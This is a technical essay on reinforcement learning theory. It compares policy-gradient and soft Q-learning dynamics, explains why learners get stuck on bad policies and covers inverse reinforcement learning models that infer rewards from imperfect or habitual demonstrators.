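In a separate test, Schulman and colleagues replaced the maximum in an ordinary deep Q-network with a soft maximum. An entropy bonus at a temperature τ of 0.1 raised scores slightly, while a penalty on KL divergence from the uniform policy lowered them. The entropy bonus differs from the KL penalty only by adding a constant τ log n at each step, where n is the number of actions. This constant, 0.18 for six actions, rewards the agent for staying alive. Schulman and colleagues suspect it may explain the improvement, and they ran each version only twice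 per game.

In *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q Learning*, Richemond and Maginnis (2017) show that maximising reward plus entropy produces the log-sum-exp, so both methods arrive at the same policy if each is trained to its optimum. Their proof is shorter than that of Schulman and colleagues, whose result is stronger because it concerns each step of learning rather than only the end point.

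### Preferences that never settle

Without the entropy term, even the final policies differ. A value learner stops changing when its estimates are right. With a directly parameterised policy, the best action has a positive advantage as long as the agent sometimes takes other actions, so its preference keeps rising relative to theirs. The rise slows as the other actions become rare, but it never stops, and the probability of the best action approaches 1.

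Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, describe an agent that receives a reward of 10 for choosing pizza and 11 for cookies. Under PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, the agent's preference for cookies grows without limit, although their reward is only slightly higher. An agent that sampled from a softmax over the rewards at temperature 1 would choose pizza 27 per cent of the time and cookies 73 per cent.

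One proposed explanation for why PPO's policy settles on one action is that its baseline, an estimate of the agent's average reward, is unstable. If the estimate fluctuates, the same good action can repeatedly earn more than the baseline. A commenter objected that the learning rate causes this fluctuation, and that the fluctuation doesn't drive the policy to one action. The gradient formula supports the objection, because the action preferences grow without limit even when every advantage is exact.

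Turner and Einhorn's remedy is to subtract the current estimate for the action taken, instead of the average over actions. An action's preference then stops rising once its estimate is correct. If the preferences and estimates all start at zero, each preference rises by the action's reward, and the policy settles at 27 and 73 per cent. For a table of preferences and a uniform starting policy, the method is the same as predicting the rewards and applying a softmax, as a reply to a reader's question confirmed. From any other starting policy π₀, the method ends at probabilities proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)), which is the best policy under a KL penalty from π₀ at temperature 1.

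The experimental evidence is thin. It comes from a small transformer trained to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The best strategy in this game is to alternate between cooperating and defecting. PPO learned to alternate almost immediately. The modified method learned mixed strategies that varied between runs, and it may have been drifting towards choosing at random.

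It also isn't obvious that an agent should keep taking the worse action. One commenter imagined a warehouse robot that receives 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a colleague. A softmax at temperature 1 would keep choosing the dangerous action about once in 24,000 decisions, indefinitely. A lower temperature would make this rarer but also make the agent almost certain to choose cookies.

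For the same reason, a KL penalty does not guarantee variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that the penalty's strength helps to determine which policy is best, and that a weak penalty tends to make that policy concentrated. With a uniform reference and a temperature of 0.1, the best policy for choosing between pizza and cookies chooses cookies more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

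### Starting from a bad policy

The difference in speed is clearest when the agent starts with a strong preference for the wrong action. Suppose one arm of a slot machine pays 1 and the other pays 0, and the agent gives the better arm a probability p of 0.01. The gap h between the two preferences is then log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6.

Under exact gradient ascent in continuous time, the better arm's preference rises at the rate p(1 − p) and the other falls at the same rate, so

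dh/dt = 2p(1 − p)

An agent that starts with a gap of size g in the wrong direction needs g + sinh(g) units of time to reach p = 0.5, where sinh(g) = (e^g − e^−g)/2. Here g is about 4.6, so the agent needs 4.6 + 49.5, or about 54 units. It needs another 54 to reach 0.99, and its shortfall from the best reward then shrinks roughly as 1/(2t).

Now give a value learner estimates that produce the same starting policy at temperature 1, and let each estimate move towards its true value at a rate equal to its error. The gap obeys

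dh/dt = 1 − h

and reaches zero after log 5.6, or 1.7 units. It then settles at 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. The policy gradient is far slower to leave the bad policy, but it overtakes the value learner in the end.

Changing the learning rates would change the ratio of 54 to 1.7, but not the way each time grows as the starting probability falls. From a starting probability of 0.001, the policy gradient takes 506 units of time and the value learner takes 2.1.

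This comparison favours the value learner, because it assumes that the agent learns an arm's reward without pulling it. If an arm's estimate changes only when the agent pulls that arm, the estimate moves on average at a rate of π(a) times its error. The learning time then depends on which estimate is wrong. If the agent correctly values the worse arm at 0 but values the better one at −4.6, it needs about 24 units of time, because it rarely pulls the undervalued arm. If instead it correctly values the better arm at 1 but values the worse one at 5.6, it needs only 2.3 units, because it often pulls the overvalued arm and corrects its estimate.

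Sampling affects the policy gradient differently. According to Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, the size of a sampled change in the preferences is proportional to

√(1 − 2π(a) + Σ_b π(b)²)

where a is the action the agent took. At the start of the example this is 1.40 for the better arm and 0.014 for the worse one. So the agent learns a lot when it pulls the better arm and gets paid, but that happens only once in 100 pulls.

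### Why the policy gradient gets stuck

With two arms, learning is slow but the better arm always gains on the other, whereas with three the best arm can fall further behind the second-best. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) considers arms that pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and an agent that starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Its average reward is 0.149. Multiplying each arm's probability by its advantage shows that the best arm's preference rises at a rate of 0.0085, while the second-best arm's rises at 0.038. The agent therefore shifts towards the second-best arm, and in the paper's simulation it needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape the bad policy.

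The worst arm helps to keep the agent on the second-best arm. Once the agent nearly always pulls the second-best arm, its average reward is close to 0.9. Occasional pulls of the worst arm lower the average below 0.9, which gives the second-best arm a positive advantage. This advantage is multiplied by a probability close to 1 when the agent updates its preference for that arm, whereas the best arm's larger advantage is multiplied by a tiny probability. In this example, the best arm gains on the second-best arm only if the agent pulls the best arm at least four times as often as the worst.

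Theoretical guarantees can hide this problem. Earlier work proved that, with exact gradients, the shortfall from the best policy falls in proportion to 1/t. But as Li and colleagues explain, the constant in that guarantee contains the square of 1/π_min, where π_min is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action in any state at any point in training. If that probability falls to 0.001, the constant includes a factor of a million.

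Li and colleagues then construct a problem in which the wait is astronomical. It has at most three actions per state, the learner knows the exact gradient, and it starts with a uniform policy. The training episodes start evenly across all the states, so Agarwal and colleagues' mismatch coefficient is no larger than the number of states. Even so, the number of steps needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is at least

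(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

where |S| is the number of states and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The problem contains a chain of important states, and the time each one takes is at least roughly the 3/2 power of the time taken by the state two places earlier. If one state took 1,000 steps, the next ones in that sequence would take about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. The construction is artificial and needs a very large number of states, so it doesn't show that typical problems behave this way.

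### Slow unlearning

Learning to make a chain of decisions is hard partly because the best action now depends on what the agent will do later. While its later choices are poor, the agent may be right to avoid an action that will become the best one once those choices improve. It must then reverse what it has learned.

In *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022) measured how long such a reversal takes. They let a learner make n updates with action-values of 1 and 0, then swapped the values and counted the updates needed to return to the starting policy. The policy gradient needs at least n updates. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, as it often does in practice, it needs at least 3n − 4√n + 1, so undoing 1,000 updates takes at least 2,875.

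By contrast, the value learner in the two-armed example can forget quickly. If its estimates have settled at 1 and 0 and the payoffs then swap, its policy returns to 50/50 after log 2 (about 0.69) units of time, however long it has been training. This again assumes that both estimates change together.

The delay caused by reversals compounds over a sequence of decisions. Laroche and Tachet des Combes describe a chain of two-way choices in which the wrong action at each point looks better until the learner has corrected the next choice. The last choice starts to improve immediately. Under the policy gradient, each earlier choice then needs at least as long to recover as it spent learning the wrong action, so each extra decision at least doubles the total time. Learning 20 decisions therefore takes more than 500,000 times as long as learning one.

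One alternative is to treat the action with the highest current value as the correct answer and train the policy on it, as in behaviour cloning. With learning rate η, this cross-entropy method needs at most 2 + (1/η) log(1 + 2ηn) updates to undo n earlier ones. At a learning rate of 0.1, it can undo 1,000 updates in at most 55. The plain version sometimes makes the policy worse, because it can shift probability from a bad action to a worse one. A modified version that penalises all the other actions equally never makes the policy worse if the values are exact.

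The cross-entropy update is fast because it uses action-values, which the learner needs to identify the best action and copy it. Laroche and Tachet des Combes list both versions of the update as incompatible with updates from single sampled actions. The policy gradient, by contrast, can work from one action and the reward that followed.

### Faster gradients

Adding entropy to the objective speeds up the policy gradient as well as changing where it ends. In the two-armed example, the equation becomes

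dh/dt = 2p(1 − p)(1 − τh)

At a temperature of 1, the last factor starts at 5.6 because the bonus favours rare actions. The probability reaches 0.5 after about 13 units of time and settles at 0.73. A soft Q-learner that stores v separately, as the Atari network did, would follow the same path. At the Atari temperature of 0.01, the bonus shortens the time to reach 0.5 only from 54 units to 52.

The natural gradient makes a bigger difference. It measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change. For a table of preferences, this cancels the factor π(a|s), so each preference moves at a rate equal to its advantage. In the example, the gap grows by 1 per unit of time, so the agent reaches a probability of 0.5 after 4.6 units and continues towards 1. Li and colleagues contrast their lower bound for the ordinary gradient with a known upper bound for the natural gradient, which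 comes within ε of the best policy in at most on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states.

With entropy added at a temperature of 1, the natural gradient gives dh/dt = 1 − h, the same equation as for the value learner that updates both estimates. This match is a case of a general result from Schulman and colleagues, who show that a soft Q-learner takes a natural-gradient step if it moves its estimates only part of the way to their targets at each step and keeps the state values fixed.

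| Learner in the two-armed example | Time to reach 0.5 | Final probability of the better arm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 54 | 1 |
| Policy gradient with entropy, τ = 1 | 13 | 0.73 |
| Natural gradient | 4.6 | 1 |
| Natural gradient with entropy, τ = 1 | 1.7 | 0.73 |
| Value estimates, both updated together | 1.7 | 0.73 |
| Value estimates, each updated only when pulled | 24 or 2.3 | 0.73 |

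The natural gradient's fast learning times depend on knowing the exact advantage of every arm, including one the agent almost never pulls. A learner that had to estimate these advantages from its own choices would lose some of that speed, as the value learner does.

Mei and Osband keep the ordinary gradient but reweight its terms. They multiply each action's contribution by

w(a) = σ( −A(a) log π(a) / η )

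where σ is the logistic function, A(a) is the advantage and η is now an adjustable temperature. The quantity −log π(a) is large for rare actions. A rare action that turns out well keeps almost its full weight, while a rare action that turns out badly has a weight close to zero. As η approaches zero, the learner ignores every action with a negative advantage. The worst arm can then no longer strengthen the favourite, and Mei and Osband prove that the best arm gains on the favourite from almost any starting point near a bad policy.

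The method helps only if there is an action worse than the favourite. In the two-armed example, the favourite is the worse arm, and the zero-temperature version takes 58 units instead of 54.

Mei and Osband also tested the method on handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly. They first trained a network for up to 10,000 steps to give the same wrong answer to every image, then trained it on the reward for 10,000 steps. The final error rose steadily with the amount of bad training when they used the ordinary gradient, but stayed about the same when they used the modified one.

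The proof requires a separate set of preferences for each state, and it fails when states share parameters. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of two states and must take a risky action with the same probability p in both. The action pays 10 in one state and −100 in the other, and doing nothing pays 0. The average reward is −45p, so the best policy is never to take the action, and the ordinary gradient leads to that policy. The zero-temperature version discards the loss of 100 because the risky action has a negative advantage in that state. It still reinforces doing nothing there, which is better than average, but this signal fades as the risky action becomes rare. Learning stops at p = 1/11, where the agent loses 4.1 per decision on average. With η = 1, it stops at about p = 0.116. The digit network also shared parameters and did well, so sharing parameters doesn't always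 cause this failure.

### The matching weakness of Boltzmann exploration

A value learner can also get stuck on a bad action. At a fixed temperature, it keeps making mistakes, so engineers often lower the temperature as learning proceeds. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that applies a softmax to each arm's average observed reward, with an inverse temperature β that may change from round to round. The paper evaluates the agent by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always pulling the best arm.

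When two arms have similar average payoffs, β must eventually become large, but raising it too early can lock the agent onto the worse arm. If the averages differ by Δ, even an agent that knows both perfectly must raise β at least as fast as log(tΔ²)/Δ. Otherwise its regret over T rounds grows faster than log(T)/Δ, the rate that good algorithms achieve. With a difference of 0.1, the required β at round 10,000 is 46. But Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also prove that if β exceeds 2 log t (18 at that round) from the start, then in some problems the agent can commit to the worse arm permanently, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

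They give an example in which the agent gets stuck. One arm always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 slightly more than half the time and otherwise pays nothing, so it is better on average. If the better arm pays nothing on its first few pulls, the agent's estimate for it is 0, and the probability of pulling it in round t is less than exp(−β/2), which is 1/t² when β = 4 log t. An agent whose estimate is still 0 after ten rounds has less than a 10 per cent chance of ever pulling the better arm again.

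The softmax fails because it ignores how much evidence supports each estimate. It treats an average of 0 from one pull the same as an average of 0 from 1,000 pulls. One workaround is to keep β constant for a long initial period and raise it afterwards. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a good bound for this, but the agent has to know Δ and the number of rounds in advance. With two arms, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, their formula gives an initial period of about 120,000 rounds.

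Their preferred solution uses the double exponential noise that underlies the softmax, but scales it for each arm in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm. Arms with little evidence get more noise, and therefore more chances. The regret is at most of order K log²(T)/Δ for K arms, and the agent doesn't need to know Δ or T. But the choice probabilities no longer follow a softmax. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) keeps the softmax and adds periods of purely random choice that lengthen over time. This brings the regret down to order K log^(1+α)(T) for any chosen α > 0.

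The sampled policy gradient needs no such repair to avoid getting stuck permanently. Mei, Zhong and colleagues prove in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2023) that it converges to the best arm with a constant learning rate, if no two arms have the same average payoff. Its changes to the preferences shrink as the policy becomes more certain, so no arm's probability can fall faster than in proportion to 1/t. Unlike the sum of 1/t² in the Boltzmann example, the sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, so the agent tries every arm infinitely often. The shortfall eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, but the constant depends on the problem and the starting policy, so a bad starting policy can still make learning very slow.

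## Starting from the policy and asking how good it is

A middle position between Boltzmann and directly parameterised policies is to let the policy take any form and state separately how far it is likely to fall short of the best possible behaviour. Mistakes then don't have to follow a softmax, but behaviour still carries some information about reward.

### Measuring the shortfall

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, base this approach on ε-optimality. A policy π is ε-optimal for a reward r if it loses less than ε compared with an optimal policy, whatever state it starts from:

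V*_r(s) − V^π_r(s) < ε for every state s

Here ε is an amount of reward, not the exploration probability of an ε-greedy agent. For a fixed policy π, R_ε(π) is the set of all reward functions under which π is ε-optimal. A small ε admits only reward functions that make π nearly optimal, and a larger ε admits more.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) use an example in *Reward Compatibility* to show why it matters how far a choice is from optimal. Someone offered a muffin, a cake or a soup eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another gives 1 for the cake and 0 for the other two. Neither makes the muffin optimal, so a test for exact optimality rejects both. But the muffin falls short by only 0.01 under the first reward and by 1 under the second, so the first is clearly the better guess.

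In large problems, a single choice can also change which rewards are consistent with exact optimality. Suppose an expert starts in one of 1,000 equally likely states and chooses once between an action worth θ and an action worth nothing, with θ the same in every state. If the expert always takes the first action, θ can be any number from 0 upwards. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, exact optimality requires θ = 0. Lazzati and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that estimating the exact set can require an observation from every state. Their graded measure averages the shortfall over starting states, so if θ = 1, the one exception gives a shortfall of only 0.001. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's definition uses the shortfall in the worst state, which is 1.

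### A prior on rewards or a prior on policies

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf describe two Bayesian models, which start from prior probabilities and update them using the recorded behaviour. Both can handle several demonstrations with different rewards, but one demonstration is enough to explain them.

The reward-policy model draws a reward from one prior and an inverse temperature β from another. Together they determine a Boltzmann-rational policy, the softmax of βQ*. The model then weights each pair of reward and β by the probability that the resulting policy gives to the recorded actions. The reward prior requires the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over the states, which separates their scale from the temperature.

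Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf themselves call a parametric form such as the softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify", and think it more natural to state a belief about how good the policy is. They don't argue this at length, but a simple calculation supports them. At a temperature of 1, an agent choosing between actions worth 1 and 0 loses 0.27 on average. With nine more actions worth 0, it loses 0.79. A modeller who believes that someone usually comes within 0.3 of the best would therefore need a different temperature for each problem.

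The policy-optimality model lets the modeller state that belief directly. It has three steps:

1. Combine a prior over policies with the record to get a posterior over policies. No reward enters this step.
2. Draw a shortfall ε from a prior, such as an exponential distribution.
3. Draw a reward from R_ε(π), in proportion to its prior weight λ.

The posterior probability that the reward lies in a set B is then an average over policies and shortfalls:

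P(r ∈ B | data) = E[ λ(B ∩ R_ε(π)) / λ(R_ε(π)) ]

Suppose we know exactly that the diner orders the dishes at 5, 8 and 12 with frequencies 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. We give equal prior weight to four candidate rewards. Under one, the diner is indifferent between the dishes. Under each of the other three, a different dish is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. We give ε an exponential prior with mean 0.5.

| What the diner values | Shortfall of his policy | Posterior probability |
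|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0 | 0.68 |
| Only the dish at 8 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Only the dish at 5 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Only the dish at 12 | 0.9 | 0.04 |

With probability 0.45, ε is below 0.3 and only indifference qualifies. With probability 0.35, ε is between 0.3 and 0.8, and indifference and valuing the dish at 8 split the probability equally. The other two rewards qualify only at larger values of ε.

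More meals would not change this table, because the model takes the policy as already known. Under a softmax at temperature 1, by contrast, ten meals in these proportions give odds of about 12 to 1 for valuing the dish at 8 over indifference, and the odds keep growing with every meal. The policy-optimality model suits an agent whose errors are systematic. If the diner orders the dish at 8 out of habit, for example, his thousandth order gives no new evidence about what he enjoys.

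The table also shows a defect in this approach. No behaviour can make another reward more probable than indifference if the two start with equal weight. This is because a reward's probability, relative to its prior weight, can only fall as its shortfall rises, and indifference has no shortfall under any policy. The softmax model avoids this defect because under it, an indifferent agent would choose at random, so the diner's non-random choices count against indifference.

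### What the 2011 experiments compared

To compute the posterior, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf sample policies that fit the record and find the shortfall of each one under each candidate reward. With 10,000 policies and 1,000 rewards, that means ten million shortfalls. For a finite set of rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with K sampled policies the expected error in the estimated values is at most

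(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 policies, the bound is 0.70, on a scale where values can reach 20.

The first experiments used a chain of five states. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learner with ε-greedy exploration, which took a random action about 1 per cent of the time, so its mistakes did not follow a softmax. With long demonstrations, the policy-optimality model needed far fewer samples than the reward-policy model. It also did consistently better than a policy that imitated the demonstrator. Each run took longer by a constant factor because of the extra shortfall calculations.

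This result mostly reflects how the two models are sampled. The simple sampler for the reward-policy model draws rewards and temperatures without using the demonstrator's record, and few of those draws fit a long record. The policy-optimality sampler starts from policies that already fit. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the softmax described the demonstrator poorly.

A second set of experiments used randomly generated tasks, with 50 demonstration steps per task. The demonstrators followed a softmax policy with inverse temperatures between 2 and 8. The reward-policy model recovered rewards whose optimal policies outperformed the demonstrators, and it did better still when it allowed rewards to differ between tasks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf left the policy-optimality model out of this comparison, so they don't show how much performance it loses when the softmax assumption is correct.

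### Weighting whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, start from a known reward and put the uncertainty in the policy. They give each complete policy a probability that depends on its expected return J(π):

p(π) ∝ μ(π) exp(β J(π))

The base measure μ sets the weight of each policy before reward is taken into account. The return of the best policy is a constant, so the exponential factor is equivalent to exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is how far a policy's return falls below the best policy's. A policy's weight therefore falls exponentially with its shortfall, but the choices within a policy need not follow a softmax.

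Their example is a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter has taken route A on each of the last four days. The usual model, which they call Boltzmann rationality, is the soft-optimal policy. It treats each choice as a fresh draw given the current state, so it still predicts route B for day five. The Boltzmann policy distribution predicts route A, because four mornings on A are evidence about which policy the commuter follows:

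P(aₜ | history) = ∫ π(aₜ|sₜ) p(π | history) dπ

For example, suppose there are only two routes, A and B, and βJ is 2 lower for always taking A than for always taking B. If every commuter sticks to one route, the probability that a commuter takes A on the first day is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If the commuter does take A that day, the probability of A on every later day is 1.

Real commuters vary more, and the base measure has to specify how much. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution in each state, with a concentration parameter α. A small α favours policies that nearly always take the same action, while α = 1 gives every mixture of actions equal weight. With α = 0.2, the probability of route A rises from 0.20 on the first day to 0.93 after four mornings on A; with α = 1, it rises from 0.34 to 0.79.

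The contrast with the soft-optimal policy depends on holding the reward fixed. A modeller who could revise the reward might conclude that the commuter likes route A. The revised model would predict day five just as well, but it would represent a habit as a preference.

Laidlaw and Dragan suggest using their distribution to infer rewards too, but leave that for later work. This would avoid the defect in the diner example, because the probabilities of all policies under a given reward must sum to 1. An indifferent diner could have any policy, so each policy gets little of the probability. With α = 1 and β = 10, the diner's actual frequencies are 2.5 times as probable if he values only the dish at 8 as they are if he is indifferent. That ratio is the limit however many meals we observe, because his whole policy counts as one draw.

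### Predicting people in a cooking game

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They used recordings that Micah Carroll and colleagues had made of pairs of people playing in three kitchen layouts. Each episode lasted about 1,200 steps, or three minutes, and the models had to predict each player's next action from the episode so far.

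The distribution covers every possible policy, so they had to approximate it. They trained a neural network that maps the game state and a list of 1,000 random numbers to action probabilities. Each list produces a different policy. Training encouraged both high returns and varied policies. They set α to 0.2 and the temperature 1/β to 0.1, the highest value at which returns did not fall close to zero. They then sampled 50,000 policies, played out an episode with each, and trained a second network to predict the next action from the earlier ones. The training used the game's reward but no human data.

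In all three layouts, neither the soft-optimal policy nor a policy trained to play optimally with a copy of itself predicted people better than chance. The Boltzmann policy distribution predicted them almost as well as behaviour cloning, even though the cloned model had trained on other people's recorded games and the distribution could adapt only to less than three minutes of the current player's actions.

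Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model can score well just by predicting "stay" often. Laidlaw and Dragan show this with a distribution over random policies that ignores the reward. It seemed to rival behaviour cloning until they removed the "stay" actions, after which it predicted poorly. The soft-optimal policy did better on the remaining actions, but still worse than the Boltzmann policy distribution and behaviour cloning. The Boltzmann policy distribution's most probable action was right slightly less often than the cloned model's. The finding that the soft-optimal policy is no better than chance therefore depends partly on how often people stood still, but it predicted worse than the other two models with or without the "stay" actions.

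Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners using each model of human behaviour, then tested them with a cloned model, rather than a person, as the other player. Partners trained with the Boltzmann policy distribution scored higher in every layout than those trained with the soft-optimal policy. Remembering the other player's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising if adapting to a person's habits is the main benefit. They suspect that policies with memory were harder to train.

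The Boltzmann policy distribution still assumes that people are near-optimal with high probability, and Laidlaw and Dragan say it may fail for very suboptimal people. This assumption can be strong in long tasks, because J adds up losses over the whole future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a habit that loses 0.1 reward at every step lowers J by 10. At Laidlaw and Dragan's setting of β = 10, this loss multiplies the policy's prior weight by e^−100. Repeated observation can overcome a low prior weight, but habits that lose more reward take longer to recognise.

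### Rewards that fit several imperfect demonstrators

A modeller who doesn't want to choose a prior can work directly with the sets of rewards. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, start with an optimal expert and add others whose shortfalls have known limits. If the optimal expert takes one action and a second expert takes another, the first action must be at least as good. If the second expert's shortfall is at most 0.1, the gap between the actions can't exceed 0.1. The second expert is therefore most informative when it acts differently from the first but does nearly as well.

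*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for an optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has a declared limit ε_k on its average shortfall, and a reward is feasible if every demonstrator's shortfall under that reward is within its limit. Kim and colleagues place the 2011 paper among methods that fit a probabilistic model, although the 2011 policy-optimality model already used sets of feasible rewards of this kind.

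Imperfect behaviour can identify a reward exactly. Suppose a route has three junctions, each with two turnings, and the correct turning is worth 1 more than the wrong one. An observer who doesn't know which turnings are correct has eight possible rewards to choose from. Three drivers each make one wrong turning, each at a different junction, and the observer knows only that no driver loses more than 1 in total. The first driver's choices leave four possible rewards, adding the second driver's leaves two, and adding the third driver's leaves only the true one.

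Which rewards remain depends largely on the declared limits. If the observer allows each driver to lose up to 2, five rewards remain, including one that gets every junction backwards. With limits below 1, no reward remains, so the observer at least learns that the limits are wrong.

A majority vote would also have found the correct turnings here, but it fails when bad demonstrators outnumber good ones. In an example adapted from Kim and colleagues, one demonstrator takes the better of two actions 99 per cent of the time and has a limit of 0.01. Another 27 always take the worse action and have a limit of 1. The feasible rewards can favour the worse action by at most about 0.01. If a soft-optimal model gives the good demonstrator an inverse temperature of 10 and the others 1, its fitted reward favours the worse action by at least 0.5. Kim and colleagues' proof covers temperatures fixed in advance,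 so a method that estimates each person's temperature could do better.

The experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. It measured how much the truly optimal policy would lose under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with feasible sets, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a soft-optimal model. Every demonstrator had a limit of 0.1 in the feasible-set method and an inverse temperature of 1 in the soft-optimal model.

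A test with a language model used five artificial demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. On average, the feasible-set method preferred the correct response over a response with at most one error 70 per cent of the time. The soft-optimal model did so 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Indifference is a problem here too, because a constant reward satisfies any set of limits. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy known to be worse. They note that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest adjusting them while checking performance on separate data. In that case, the method needs no prior over policies but still needs a judgement about how good the demonstrators are.

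### Whether the prior just moves the assumption

One objection to this approach is that a prior over policies is also an assumption about behaviour, so replacing the softmax with a prior only swaps one assumption for another. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's preferred model requires a prior over policies, a prior over shortfalls and a weighting of rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan have to choose β and a base measure. These choices affect the results, as α did in the two-route example. In Overcooked, α = 0.2 predicted people better than α = 1 in all three layouts.

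The objection also applies to the softmax, which is an extreme prior because it gives all the probability to one policy once the reward and temperature are fixed. With a broader prior, a model can learn from a mistake that this policy makes improbable. If the commuter keeps taking route A, the predictions for both values of α approach certainty, so the choice between them eventually stops mattering. The objection therefore matters little for predicting actions in states that the agent visits often.

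The prior matters more in states that the agent rarely visits. If the policy-optimality model's prior treats all action probabilities as equally likely, independently in each state, the policies it samples will act more or less at random in states where no actions were recorded. The 2011 definition of shortfall takes the worst state, so this random behaviour counts against every reward under which those states matter, and the model is biased towards rewards that make the agent indifferent between actions. The Boltzmann policy distribution does better because it favours policies that act sensibly in unvisited states. But its base measure also treats the states independently, so its formula connects actions in different states only through their joint effect on the return. Any further tendency to act alike in similar states comes from the neural network that approximates the distribution.

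The objection is strongest for inferring rewards, because observing more behaviour cannot correct the prior on shortfalls. As Armstrong and Mindermann argued, the link between behaviour and reward has to come from something other than the behaviour. Stating that link as a shortfall helps because outside evidence about shortfalls sometimes exists. A taxi company that has timed its drivers against the fastest routes may know that they lose at most five minutes a trip. If the reward is time saved, the company could use that figure directly as a limit on the shortfall. To use it in a softmax model, the company would first have to assume how the drivers' mistakes are distributed.

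## When the assumed pattern of mistakes is wrong

A Boltzmann model makes more specific assumptions about mistakes than a limit on the shortfall does. It assumes that mistakes are independent of one another and become rarer the more reward they lose. Habits violate both assumptions, because they repeat the same mistake and can persist even when it loses a lot of reward.

Suppose a commuter has three routes worth 10, 9 and 0. He takes the best on 60 per cent of days, the second-best on 10 per cent, and the worst on 30 per cent because it was the first one he learned. Fitting a Boltzmann model at temperature 1 to these choices makes the best route worth 1.79 (log 6) more than the second-best, but only 0.69 (log 2) more than the worst. The model identifies the best route but ranks the other two in the wrong order, so if the best route closed, a navigation system that relied on the model would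 send him along the worst one. If habit led him to take the worst route most often, the model would rank that route first, and more days of data would only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong estimate.

### Which errors the model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines when a wrong model still gives an acceptable answer. Let f be the observer's model, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and let g be the function that really produces the agent's behaviour. With unlimited data, an observer who assumes f settles on a reward r̂ for which

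f(r̂) = g(r)

where r is the agent's true reward. The model f is robust to g if every such r̂ is equivalent to r. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f gives an equivalent reward when it is correct, and that g never produces a policy that f rules out.

The paper calls two rewards equivalent in a weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. It proves that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ by a positive scale factor, by shaping, or by changes to the rewards for particular next states that leave each action's expected reward the same.

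It also proves a lemma that makes robustness easy to check. A model f is robust to g exactly when g(r) = f(t(r)) for some function t that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the agent must behave as f predicts for some reward equivalent to its own.

Under the stronger meaning, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong β. Shaping doesn't change the model's predictions, and neither do changes that preserve each action's expected reward, which leaves only the scale factor.

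Under the weaker meaning, the Boltzmann-rational model works for many more patterns of mistakes. It always infers that the actions an agent takes most often are the optimal ones. The inferred optimal policies are therefore correct if, in every state, the agent's most frequent action is its best or, when several actions are tied for best, if the agent takes those equally often and more often than any other. The pattern of mistakes doesn't otherwise matter. They can be habitual, and serious mistakes can be more common than minor ones, as with the commuter who takes the best route on 60 per cent of days.

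A model in which the agent chooses evenly among all its optimal actions tolerates no misspecification. Replacing a reward with another that has the same optimal policies leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so no different g can satisfy the lemma. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) describe the optimality model as highly sensitive to misspecification, the Boltzmann-rational model as robust to at least a moderate amount, and the soft-optimal model as between the two.

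An observer can also go wrong by assuming that an agent is Boltzmann-rational when it is soft-optimal, or the reverse. In the earlier example, action A led to one option worth 1 and action B led to four options worth 0.9 each. A soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 picks B 78 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer that B's options are worth 1.29 more than A's, when they are worth 0.1 less. If B's options are instead worth 1.1 each and the agent is Boltzmann-rational, it picks B 52 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes soft-optimality would subtract a bonus of log 4 that the agent never received, and wrongly conclude that A is better.

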